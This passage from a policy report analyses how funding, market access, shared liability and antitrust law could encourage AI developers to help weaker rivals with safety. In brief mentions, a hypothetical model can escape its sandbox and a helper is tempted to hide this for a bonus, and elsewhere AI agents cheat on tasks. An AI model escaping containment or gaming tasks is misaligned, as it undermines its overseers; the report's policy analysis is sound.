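None of these reviews describes a helper that deliberately cheated, although the American records were too poor to rule it out. The table therefore lists risks that follow from each rule, with possible safeguards.

| What earns the reward | How a helper could exploit it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Hours and expenses | Send junior staff, or stretch out the work | Name the staff and tasks in advance, and have an outsider check them |
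| Credit towards a subcontracting goal | Choose a firm it would have helped anyway | Let the funder choose from a list of firms in need |
| Access to reserved contracts | Use the small firm's status to win work and teach it little | Require the small firm to do a substantial share of the work |
| A better inspection result | Coach the partner for the inspection, or hide problems | Test without warning, then test again a year later |
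| A bonus that rises with costs | Spend more than necessary | Fix the bonus in advance |

Under either kind of payment, a helper that chooses its own partner has little reason to pick the firm in greatest need. A mentor that receives its costs will tend to choose a firm that could be useful to it, and a helper that hopes for a bonus will choose one that is about to improve. But when regulators chose partners for the hospitals, the partnerships often didn't work. One compromise is for the funder to list weaker firms, let them and the helpers choose each other, and pay helpers more for taking on a difficult case.

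Pairing firms run by relatives is a cruder way to exploit a scheme. In the law for the 2016 fiscal year, Congress explicitly barred a mentor and a protégé from taking part together if certain relatives own or manage both. AI developers have more complicated connections, such as shared investors or a cloud company that supplies one and competes with the other. A funder would need to decide which of these disqualify a pair.

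The most dangerous effect of a results bonus on safety work is that it gives the helper a financial interest in its partner's reputation. Suppose that a week before the test that decides the bonus, an engineer from the stronger AI developer discovers that the weaker developer's model can sometimes escape its sandbox. If the test doesn't cover containment, reporting the problem could cause delays and cost the helper its bonus, while the helper would lose nothing by keeping quiet unless there was an accident. Payment for effort doesn't create this conflict, although the helper may still keep quiet to stay on good terms with its partner. The contract should therefore require the helper to report serious dangers and guarantee that it won't lose money by doing so.

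### Paying for safety work with hidden results

Some safety improvements are easy to test. An outsider can attack a model's safeguards before and after the stronger developer helps, and count how many attacks succeed. Other improvements, such as a better incident response plan or a clear rule about who can stop a release, may have no visible effect for years.

A bonus for only the part of the work that is measured can make the whole programme worse. Suppose a helper has 100 days. Each day spent on blocking known attacks prevents $100,000 of expected harm, and each day spent on incident response prevents $150,000. If the helper receives a flat daily rate and divides its time equally, it prevents $12.5 million of harm. If the funder adds a bonus that depends only on a test of whether known attacks are blocked, and the helper spends all 100 days on that, it earns the bonus but prevents only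 $10 million of harm. The funder may never notice the loss because the test result looks excellent.

Payment for effort is the better basis for this kind of work, and the American audits show which checks it needs. An independent reviewer should confirm the work before each payment, and someone should interview the weaker partner's engineers without the helper present. The engineers' signature on the helper's report is weaker evidence than an interview, because a company receiving free help has little reason to complain. The reviewer should also look for changes that are hard to fake, for example by running an unannounced incident drill.

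Reimbursing costs would probably not be enough to attract an AI developer, however. English hospitals also took part out of public service, and defence mentors also gained better suppliers. In the earlier invented example, the stronger developer needed $4 million to break even but spent only $2 million on staff, so reimbursement would leave it $2 million short. Monitor's scale would cover the shortfall only if the helper were certain to earn the full 100 per cent bonus. A fixed fee of $2 million on top of costs would cover it without making the helper's pay depend on its partner's cooperation. The funder could pay the fee in instalments and stop if the reviewer found that the helper was sending the wrong people or withholding help.

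A results bonus still makes sense where outsiders can run a good test that the helper hasn't seen, and can repeat it on the developer's next model. The bonus should be a fixed sum, small enough that it isn't worth neglecting the invisible work to earn it, and part of it should be held back until the later test. If Monitor had held back half of each bonus for a few years, a helper would have had some reason to care whether its partner was still doing well after leaving special measures.

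## Access and shared liability as incentives

Apart from reserved contracts for joint ventures, the schemes described so far depend on a funder. A government can also create incentives without grants, either by letting a company into a market only once its partner meets a safety standard or by making companies pay for one another's accidents.

### How US airlines check their partners

Code-sharing lets an American airline put its own flight code on a foreign airline's flights and sell passengers the whole journey. In 1998, Swissair Flight 111, a code-share flight with Delta Air Lines, crashed off Nova Scotia and killed 229 people. Until then, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2005), the US Department of Transportation had relied on foreign governments to oversee their own airlines. Its safety agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had no authority to inspect foreign aircraft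 that never entered the United States. In 2000, the department therefore required American airlines to check their partners' safety themselves.

An American airline must still audit its foreign partner and send the FAA the results before any shared flight can operate, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Code Sharing*. Under the department and FAA's *Codeshare Safety Program Guidelines* (2015), the partner's home country must first have a Category 1 rating, which means its aviation authority meets the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. The FAA must also accept the American airline's audit method. Auditors then visit the partner and check its staff licensing, flight operations, aircraft, handling of dangerous goods and safety management against the international standards. They may not have a financial interest in the partner,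 and they must tell it about any failing within 24 hours.

The audit isn't complete until the partner has corrected every failing. The American airline's safety director then signs a statement that the partner already complies, since promises of future work aren't enough. The FAA reviews the audit and advises the department, which decides whether to authorise the arrangement. Afterwards, the American airline monitors its partner's accidents, finances and staff turnover, and repeats the audit every 24 months. If the FAA downgrades the partner's country, all code-sharing with that country's airlines stops immediately, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*.

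Both airlines do this work to gain access to passengers. The foreign airline fixes its failings to win the partnership, and the American airline audits its partner to earn the ticket revenue. Liability is also an incentive to audit well. FAA officials told GAO that they were comfortable with airlines using their own staff as auditors, because a sound audit limits an airline's liability for its partner.

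### What the airline audits achieved

GAO examined a random sample of 149 audit reports from the programme's first years. It estimated that the audits had found about 2,000 failings, and that three-quarters of the audits had found at least one. Some partners had no policy on drug and alcohol testing. One American airline official told GAO that foreign airlines had restructured programmes, rewritten manuals and adopted new management techniques to become partners. A pairing scheme is meant to encourage such changes, although this is only one official's account.

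Enforcement was much weaker than the rule. For 68 per cent of the failings, GAO could not find enough documentation to show that the partner had fixed them. FAA staff spent two to four hours on each report and mostly relied on the signed statement. The FAA raised no objection to one partner with dozens of failings, and an audit two years later found many of them again. One airline's contractor did 31 of the audits in the sample and found nothing wrong in more than half of them.

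The American airline has a conflict of interest, since failing its partner in an audit would cost it revenue. Between February 2000 and September 2004, the department authorised or renewed code-share arrangements 270 times and suspended none over known safety concerns. But the FAA returned 18 of the 50 audit reports it reviewed in one year for further action, and airlines sometimes gave up on a partner because they expected the FAA to object. In December 2006, the department clarified how airlines should document repairs, according to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Aviation Safety*.

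None of this shows whether the audits prevented crashes. Airline safety officials knew of no fatal accidents on their foreign code-share routes between 2000 and 2005, but such accidents are so rare that there might have been none without the audits. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes a US official who believes the country ratings have probably improved international aviation safety more than any other programme. But he was praising his own government's work, and the ratings assess national regulators, so his opinion is weak evidence about the audits of individual airlines.

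The closest AI equivalent of a code-share is a cloud company selling another developer's models. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, sells access to some OpenAI models. A regulator could require cloud companies to audit each developer's testing, safeguards and containment before listing its models. A developer that needed the sales would then have reason to fix its failings, and might pay a stronger developer to help.

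The condition would work best on small developers, because large ones can sell directly to customers. The auditors would also need a common standard, and AI developers have nothing as widely accepted as the international aviation rules. Even in aviation, one American airline official thought the industry's own audit might be too expensive for some small foreign airlines.

### Conditions on the most capable cyber models

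The standard terms for using an AI model through an API, which lets one company's software call another's model, mostly limit what customers do with the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, prohibit harmful uses and the use of their models to build competing ones. They attach stricter conditions to models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved users models that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. The first tier, Daybreak Blue, is for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to incidents. The second, Daybreak Red, is open only to organisations. It also covers authorised attacks on a company's own systems and includes specialised models. Applicants may have to describe their cybersecurity capabilities and planned work. OpenAI considers their identity, the risks and how much they could strengthen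 cybersecurity more widely, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Approved users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't pass the access on to their customers.

Some of these conditions make recipients more secure. Individual users must verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key, and OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to comply or lose access. Organisations that want GPT-6 Cyber need separate approval and must complete a security setup.

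In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. By late May, these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced about 150 more participants, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. A newer model is available to approved security teams and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

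In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic says it aims to give defenders time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers obtain similar models. That gives it a reason to approve organisations that run important software, whether or not they are good at AI safety.

| Type of access | What the recipient must do | Safety practice required |
|---|---|---|
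| Airline code-share | Pass an audit every 24 months and correct every failing | Yes, across the airline's operations |
| Daybreak Blue for individuals | Verify identity, use a security key and do only authorised work | Account security |
| Daybreak Red | Pass stronger checks and control which staff have access | Security around the borrowed model |
| Project Glasswing | Meet Anthropic's security requirements | Security |

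Security is among the conditions, but neither company appears to require recipients to test their own AI models more thoroughly or to help another developer, though both could. Google and Microsoft were among Glasswing's first partners, according to AFP's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026), so Anthropic has already let companies that build their own models use a restricted one. It could offer its next restricted model only to developers that had passed an outside test of containment. A rival would accept this condition only until it had an equally good model of its own, which may not take long.

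Daybreak also includes a partner programme in which OpenAI's engineers help cybersecurity companies and consultancies build and validate products, including their safeguards and controls. The partners gain a product to sell, and OpenAI gains a route to their customers. OpenAI therefore has much the same reason to help as a defence contractor has to improve a supplier. It would have less reason to help a competing AI developer.

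### Sharing AI benefits between states

Some researchers have proposed a similar bargain between countries. A leading AI state, usually the United States, would offer others money, monitored use of advanced models or military protection. In return, the other countries would regulate AI development at home and keep dangerous models from spreading. In Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, for example, a coalition of states shares the benefits of AI partly to compensate members for the burden of regulation. These proposals make safety practice an explicit condition, but none describes an agreement in force.

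Monitored access is convenient to offer because the provider can withdraw it from a country that breaks its promises, but the provider can also withdraw it from one that keeps them. In early June 2026, the European Commission confirmed that Anthropic had invited the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to join Project Glasswing. Less than three weeks later, a US export order had cut ENISA off, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). Some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, kept their access to the preview model. By the end of the month, the US government had allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026).

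This kind of uncertainty makes access a weaker incentive. Suppose a country must spend $12 million on safety to qualify for a model that would be worth $5 million a year to it for the three years before the model becomes obsolete. If access is secure, it is worth $15 million and the country accepts. If each year begins with a 30 per cent chance that the provider's government ends access permanently, the expected benefit falls to about $7.7 million (5 × (0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343)), and the country declines.

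The two sides could proceed in small steps that either could reverse, or the provider could put money in escrow that it would forfeit if it withdrew access without cause. Handing over the model itself would be more convincing, but the recipient could then use it without supervision, and the provider would have given away some of its power as well as some of the benefits.

### Making developers pay for each other's accidents

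Shared liability doesn't require anyone to offer access. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, starts from the fact that no AI developer could pay for a large enough disaster. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage, and one estimate puts the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States at $16 trillion. A developer can lose only what it has, so it has no financial reason to guard against harm beyond that amount, and victims aren't compensated for the excess.

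Friedman proposes that when a leading developer causes a catastrophe and can't cover the damages, all the others should pay the rest. Each would contribute in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from computing power, model size and AI revenue. Insurance guaranty associations in American states already work similarly, making other insurers pay the claims of one that fails.

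This would increase *b*, the stronger partner's loss from an accident at the weaker one, in the earlier fee formula. In the invented example, *b* was $300 million, and the stronger partner needed a $4 million fee to make an accident 1 percentage point less likely. Suppose the weaker partner can pay only $100 million of the $2 billion of harm, so the other developers must pay the remaining $1.9 billion between them.

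| Stronger partner's share of the $1.9 billion | Its total loss from an accident | Gain or loss from helping without a fee |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | Loses $4.0 million |
| 10 per cent | $490 million | Loses $2.1 million |
| 25 per cent | $775 million | Gains $0.75 million |
| 50 per cent | $1,250 million | Gains $5.5 million |

With a 25 per cent share, the stronger partner could cover the weaker one's $0.5 million shortfall and still gain $0.25 million. The government would spend nothing on the partnership. The stronger partner would also have reason to police its rival, perhaps by demanding an outside audit.

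A stronger developer would still need some way to get a weaker rival to accept its help with safety. Friedman suggests that developers could form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its members, as many large American law firms have done despite competing with each other. Members that met a minimum safety standard would receive basic cover, and those that adopted further practices would receive more. A developer that refused help would have less insurance or pay more for it.

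The arrangement depends on courts holding developers liable. As Friedman acknowledges, if victims can rarely prove that an AI developer caused their losses, its rivals have little to fear from its accidents.

### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear operators have shared liability since the 1970s, under the Price-Anderson Act. As of 2024, the operator of a large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of insurance for the site. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and the contributions provide about $16 billion. Unlike the developers in Friedman's proposal, operators face the same maximum for every reactor, however risky it is, and the Act limits their total liability.

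Operators have never had to pay into the shared layer. Ordinary insurance covered the roughly $71 million in claims and legal costs from the Three Mile Island accident. The Act therefore shows that an industry can accept shared liability, but not how operators would react to a large bill for a competitor's mistake.

Nuclear plant operators police one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspection teams include staff on loan from other operators and visit each plant about every two years. The Institute grades the plants, and chief executives learn how their peers have done. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a badly run plant costs its owner more to insure even if it never has an accident. This is fairly close to a working pairing scheme, since the visiting engineers also take ideas back to their own plants.

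The shared layer probably isn't the main reason for this cooperation. When operators founded the Institute, they feared that one more serious accident would turn the public and regulators against every plant in the country, so their *b* was already very high. Most American plants have also served separate regions, so operators lost few customers by helping one another. A rival's accident would hurt AI developers just as much, but they would lose much more by making that rival stronger.

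### Free riders, careless rivals and small firms

When many developers share the bill, each may wait for another to help the weaker partner. Suppose ten developers would each pay 10 per cent of the $1.9 billion. Help would save them $19 million together on average, but any one of them that helped alone would lose $2.1 million. A mutual could solve this by funding a pairing scheme. The helper needs $2.1 million and the weaker partner $0.5 million, so the other nine members could each pay about $290,000 to cover both and save $1.9 million on average.

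It is also unfair to make careful developers pay for careless ones. Friedman answers that safer developers would pay smaller shares. But the proposed inputs of computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure a developer's size, and would not distinguish the safeguards that withstood FAR.AI's attacks from those that failed. A fairer formula would need reliable safety tests, which a bonus for results also needs.

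A fairer formula would also have a drawback. If the stronger partner's good safety record reduced its share from 25 to 10 per cent, the partner would lose $2.1 million by helping instead of gaining $0.75 million. The most careful developers are the best helpers, and a low share removes much of their reason to help. A mutual could avoid this by giving them the low share and paying them a fee for helping.

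Careless developers might also take more risks if they expected others to pay. To prevent this, Friedman would normally have the developer at fault pay everything it could before the others contributed. That developer would then fare the same as under ordinary law, so any new pressure to be careful would have to come from its rivals. Friedman also considers starting the shared payments earlier, possibly as loans, to save a developer whose collapse would set back safety work.

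A single bill could ruin a small developer. Even a 5 per cent share of $1.9 billion is $95 million. A government could exempt small developers from contributing, but larger developers would then pay for accidents at companies that never had to pay for accidents at larger ones. The larger developers might decide that keeping small rivals out of the market was cheaper than making them safe, which is partly a question for antitrust law.

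Shared liability also becomes a weaker incentive as disasters get larger. A $16 trillion bill would bankrupt the whole industry, so developers would again have no financial reason to prevent the harm they couldn't pay for. Shared liability is better suited to accidents that would ruin one company but not all of them.

### Who is responsible when a helped developer fails

A rule about who pays when a developer runs out of money doesn't determine who was at fault. The EU AI Act places safety duties on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A provider can borrow a rival's engineers to do this work, but it remains responsible for the result. The European Commission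 can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice is a voluntary way for providers to demonstrate compliance. Signatories to its safety and security chapter recognise that sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure is efficient. The chapter also simplifies compliance for small and medium-sized companies, which may not have to file some reports. But signatories have no duty to help a weaker developer and receive no credit for doing so. The concessions depend on a company's size, so they wouldn't apply to a developer as large as Alibaba, even if its safety practice were weak.

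Giving advice does not by itself make a helper a provider under the Act, but the helper may still be liable under ordinary civil law. In many American courts, a party that undertakes to help another protect the public can be liable for physical harm caused by its carelessness if that carelessness increased the danger or somebody relied on its work. This rule could cover a developer that tested a partner's safeguards badly and declared them sound.

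Supplying software carries a different risk. New EU product liability rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover software and can make the manufacturer of a defective component liable along with the manufacturer of the product. A helper that supplied a faulty safety filter might therefore be liable in cases where one that only explained how to build a filter would not be.

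The risk of being sued for bad advice can cancel the incentives described above. Suppose help reduces the chance of an accident from 3 to 2 per cent, and an accident carries a one-in-ten chance that a court orders the helper to pay $1 billion. The expected cost is 0.02 × 0.1 × $1 billion = $2 million. This would raise the helper's minimum fee from $4 million to $6 million. Under shared liability with a 25 per cent share, it would turn the helper's $0.75 million gain into a loss of $1.25 million. A company that did not help would still owe its share after an accident, but nobody could sue it for bad advice.

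A helper with complete immunity could be careless because it would have nothing to lose. A contract could make the helper liable for careless work up to a fixed limit and have the funder or the mutual pay any claims above it. Victims who hadn't signed the contract could still sue the helper, so the cover would have to include the helper's legal defence as well as any damages.

The contract should also record who made each decision. In the airline scheme, the American company's safety director signs for the partner's compliance and can refuse. A stronger AI developer usually couldn't stop its partner from releasing a model, so it shouldn't have to vouch for the release. It could sign a narrower statement listing the tests it had run, the weaknesses it had found and those that remained. If the partner released the model anyway, the statement would show that the partner had been warned.

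## Competition between partners and antitrust law

The partners will usually still be competitors, even if a contract settles who pays when help goes wrong. Each has reason to worry about how the other will use what it learns. Their agreement is also subject to antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree to.

### What each partner has to fear

Good safety practice can help a developer win customers. A bank that buys AI agents, for example, wants to know that they will stay inside the systems it gives them, so it may prefer a developer that is unusually good at containment. Suppose the stronger partner earns $400 million a year from customers it won this way and keeps a quarter of that as profit. If 5 per cent of this business moves to the weaker partner once the two are equally good at containment, the stronger partner loses $5 million in profit, the same loss as in the earlier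 invented example. If 25 per cent moves, it loses $25 million, and the scheme is no longer worth funding.

A helper that competes with its partner might join the scheme but hold back, as managers in the Nanchang trial seem to have done with their competitors.

The weaker partner may fear becoming dependent on the helper. Suppose it builds its products around the helper's safety filter, and replacing the filter would cost $5 million. The helper can later raise the filter's price by almost that much before switching becomes cheaper. A funder can reduce this risk by requiring the helper to provide full documentation and a permanent licence for anything it installs.

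The weaker partner may also fear a takeover. Hospital trusts preferred partners that didn't compete with them partly for this reason. After six months inside a company, a helper knows roughly what the company is worth and who its best engineers are. The agreement could bar the helper from bidding for its partner for two years.

A promise not to hire the partner's engineers needs more care, because it restricts competition for staff. In 2010, Google, Apple and four other companies settled a US Department of Justice case over agreements not to approach each other's employees. A no-hire promise is easier to defend if it covers only the engineers in the partnership and ends soon after the partnership does.

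### OpenAI's promise to assist a competitor

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and to assist that project instead. This appears to put safety ahead of rivalry altogether. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It says a typical trigger for the promise might be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

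The promise leaves almost every decision to OpenAI. It doesn't specify who estimates the other project's chances or who judges whether that project is safety-conscious. OpenAI could also argue that it was just as close to AGI, so nobody was ahead. The Charter leaves the details of any assistance to case-by-case agreements, and a competitor probably couldn't enforce the promise in court. OpenAI isn't known to have invoked the promise. It is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound, and its investors and customers would now lose a great deal if it stopped competing.

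The two parts of OpenAI's promise, to stop competing and to assist a rival, carry different legal risks. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, and it could probably lend a rival some safety engineers. But an agreement with the rival to stop competing could be illegal, even if the motive were good.

### What American antitrust law forbids

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. It also prohibits monopolisation, which a company can commit alone. A developer that decides on its own to postpone a model has made no agreement, so it normally faces little legal risk under the Act.

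Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal *per se*, meaning they won't consider whether the result was beneficial. They judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. Whoever brings the case must show that the agreement harms competition, for instance by raising prices or lowering quality. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, perhaps by producing a better product. They may still lose if a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

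Safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and companies can't escape the Act by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An unnamed expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case as a reason courts and agencies may not excuse a loss of competition because it makes AI safer.

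This is a serious problem for developers that want to slow down together, but much less of one for mentoring. A mentor doesn't need to argue that safety matters more than competition, because it is helping a competitor offer a better product. The lost profit that makes a mentor reluctant to help is partly a sign that the market has become more competitive, which is a good argument in court.

### Four clauses of a mentoring agreement

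Suppose two AI developers agree that one will spend six months improving the other's containment. Their draft agreement has four clauses with different legal risks.

| Clause | How an American court would probably judge it | Risk | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partners share test methods | By its effects | Low | Share methods, and results only for the weaker partner's model |
| They tell each other their release dates | By its effects, though it could also be evidence of collusion | Moderate to high | Tell only the visiting engineers when testing must finish |
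| They delay a launch together | Possibly as illegal in itself | High | Let each company decide alone |
| They refuse to help other developers | By its effects, or as illegal in itself if they control something rivals need | Moderate to high | Let the helper decide alone whom to help next |

The law on information exchange mainly concerns prices, costs and future plans. A method for checking whether an agent can escape its sandbox is none of these. The antitrust risk rises if the partners also exchange test results for unreleased models, since those reveal what each company will soon be able to sell.

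Release dates are more sensitive because there are so few leading developers. A company that knows its main rival will launch nothing before March can keep its prices high until then, even if the two never discuss prices. If both then postpone their models, a court may infer that they had an understanding. The helper's visiting engineers need to know when their work must be finished, but its sales staff don't, so the engineers can promise to keep the date to themselves.

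A joint delay limits output because customers get fewer products, or get them later, than if the companies had competed. In 1969, the Department of Justice accused the large American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled the case. The same reasoning could apply to safety practice if two developers agreed that neither would introduce better safeguards before the other.

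A funder can get some of the benefit of a delay without an agreement between rivals by paying the weaker partner only if it keeps its model off the market until the model passes an outside test. The condition must not depend on when the stronger partner releases its own model, and the stronger partner should have no part in setting it. It would be much harder to defend the bargain suggested by Stafford and Trager's model, in which a leader shares knowledge in return for a limit on speed, because competitors would be agreeing to that limit with each other.

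An American company generally has no duty to help its rivals. But if two companies agree to refuse help to a third, a court may treat the agreement as a boycott. Companies have also used safety standards to exclude rivals. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited new members to vote at a meeting of a fire-safety association, and the association kept plastic conduit out of its model code. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that one of the companies behind the plan was not immune from antitrust liability. A helper with only ten suitable engineers has a good reason to turn other developers away, but it should make that decision without consulting its partner.

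### What antitrust risk adds to the fee

Customers and competitors can sue under the Sherman Act and, if they win, recover three times their damages. Suppose a helper thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of losing such a case, with damages of $50 million before tripling. Its expected cost is 0.01 × 3 × $50 million = $1.5 million, so its minimum fee rises from $4 million to $5.5 million. This calculation leaves out legal fees and senior staff time.

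In practice, a company's lawyers may forbid contact with other developers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' worries as a central reason the companies don't cooperate more. It refers to a 2024 analysis in which the Institute for Law & AI predicted that cautious lawyers would block most communication between ordinary employees of different companies. That would rule out mentoring, which consists largely of such communication.

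Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for six large AI companies, has testified about distillation, in which one developer trains a model on another's outputs. According to Just Security, he said that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and that it had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Distillation directly harms these companies, so they have a strong commercial reason to cooperate against it. Their failure to do so is therefore better evidence of fear of antitrust law than a failure to help a rival would be.

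Fear of antitrust liability hasn't prevented all cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an antitrust exemption. A developer that doesn't want to help a competitor may also use antitrust law as an excuse, and Just Security acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries could be part of the explanation for limited cooperation. A funder could test whether antitrust law is the real obstacle by arranging legal clearance for a particular partnership and seeing whether the companies then sign.

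### Protection available at the end of 2026

In December 2024, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors and did not replace them. Under one of the guidelines' safe harbours, the agencies would normally not challenge a research collaboration if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. A mentoring pair might have qualified if its agreement was a form of research and contained nothing illegal in itself.

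In February 2026, the antitrust agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines and asked for public comments. RAND, the Mercatus Center's Alden Abbott and several others urged them to cover cooperation on AI security risks, according to Just Security. As of August, the agencies had issued no guidance on the subject.

Companies were once afraid that warning each other about hackers would break antitrust law. In April 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued a joint statement that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Doubts remained, and in December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempted such sharing from antitrust law. A developer might rely on this exemption to warn a partner about an attack on its network, but probably not to teach the partner how to test a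 model for dangerous biological knowledge.

| Source of protection | What it offers a mentoring pair | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration guidelines (2000) | Safe harbours for some cooperation | Withdrawn in December 2024 |
| Cyber threat statement (2014) and law (2015) | Protection for sharing information about cyber threats | Neither covers most AI safety practice |
| Business review letter | The Department of Justice's view of a specific plan | Often takes months and doesn't bind private plaintiffs |
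| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Judgement by effects, and no tripling of damages after notice | Covers joint research, development and production, which may not include mentoring |
| Banks–Schiff bill (2026) | An exemption for sharing help and, after notice, for joint delays | Not law at the start of December 2026 |

Companies can describe their plan to the Department of Justice and request a business review letter saying whether the department would challenge it. The FTC offers advisory opinions for the same purpose. If partners notify both agencies within 90 days of signing an agreement, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits anyone who later sues over the notified conduct to actual damages. In the invented example, notification would reduce the helper's expected cost from $1.5 million to $0.5 million.

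Just Security considers these routes poorly suited to AI because researchers need to react within days and often have no formal contract. This is a good objection when one developer discovers a flaw that also affects its rivals. But a mentoring scheme has a written contract, a fixed list of tasks and months of preparation, so the partners could apply for a letter while the funder was still diagnosing the weaker partner's problems. The scheme's organiser could also request a letter for a template contract, which would spare each pair much of the work.

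The lawyer Evan Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that existing routes leave developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. None gives complete protection, because a federal agency's opinion doesn't prevent a competitor from suing or a state from enforcing its own law.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would give developers much firmer protection. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides are its sponsors in the House (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), contains two exemptions. One lets companies exchange information or assistance about certain AI security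 risks. The other lets them agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, provided they first send the Department of Justice written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction.

The bill defines assistance to include personnel, software and data, so the exemption for assistance could easily cover lending engineers to a rival. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, states that companies must give notice before any coordinated action, but the bill requires notice only for delays and other limits, so mentors could start work without giving notice.

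The bill applies fairly clearly to three of the four clauses in the hypothetical agreement. The exemption for assistance covers sharing test methods but not boycotting other developers, and delaying a launch together requires notice. Its application to exchanging release dates is less clear. The partners would have to show that they exchanged the dates to reduce a security risk, which is plausible only for the engineers who need to plan the tests.

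The bill covers risks such as help with biological weapons, loss of human control over a model, damage to critical infrastructure, and theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. It does not cover every safety practice, so a developer that taught another to protect children from harmful conversations would normally have to rely on ordinary antitrust law.

Companies would also have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct served another purpose. If a scheme pays its helpers well, a competitor might argue that a helper took part for the money. A competitor could object in the same way to lessons that also make a product more attractive, such as how to stop AI agents from cheating on tasks. Congress could prevent such disputes by stating that payment from an independent funder doesn't disqualify a helper.

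The weaker partner would have to adopt controls that limit its use of the help for other purposes. Even then, the exemption would be a defence to a lawsuit, so it would reduce a company's chance of losing a case more than its chance of being sued.

The bill would probably do little for Chinese developers, which make up three of the five lowest-graded companies in the Future of Life Institute's index. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office, presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage. An American company that helped Alibaba or DeepSeek would have trouble arguing that Congress intended the bill to cover such help.

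### What became of the bill

The Senate sent the bill, S. 5105, to its Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design*. Its supporters had also tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Latta proposed in June, contains nearly the same exemption and was apparently meant for the House defence bill. It is stricter in one respect, because it would require companies planning a delay to notify the FTC as well as the Department of Justice.

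Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. The word "sought" in the title suggests that the exemption may since have been removed.

The defence bill was still unfinished in late November. The House had passed its version, and lawmakers hoped to pass a final one by the end of the year, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Much of the attention had already moved to chip exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had led to demands for stricter export controls in the same bill. At the start of December, it was uncertain whether the final text would contain any antitrust exemption.

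If it doesn't, and Congress doesn't pass S. 5105 separately, the bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses. Schiff and Whitesides are Democrats and Banks and Latta are Republicans, so the change of majority wouldn't necessarily end the effort.

### Competition law in the European Union

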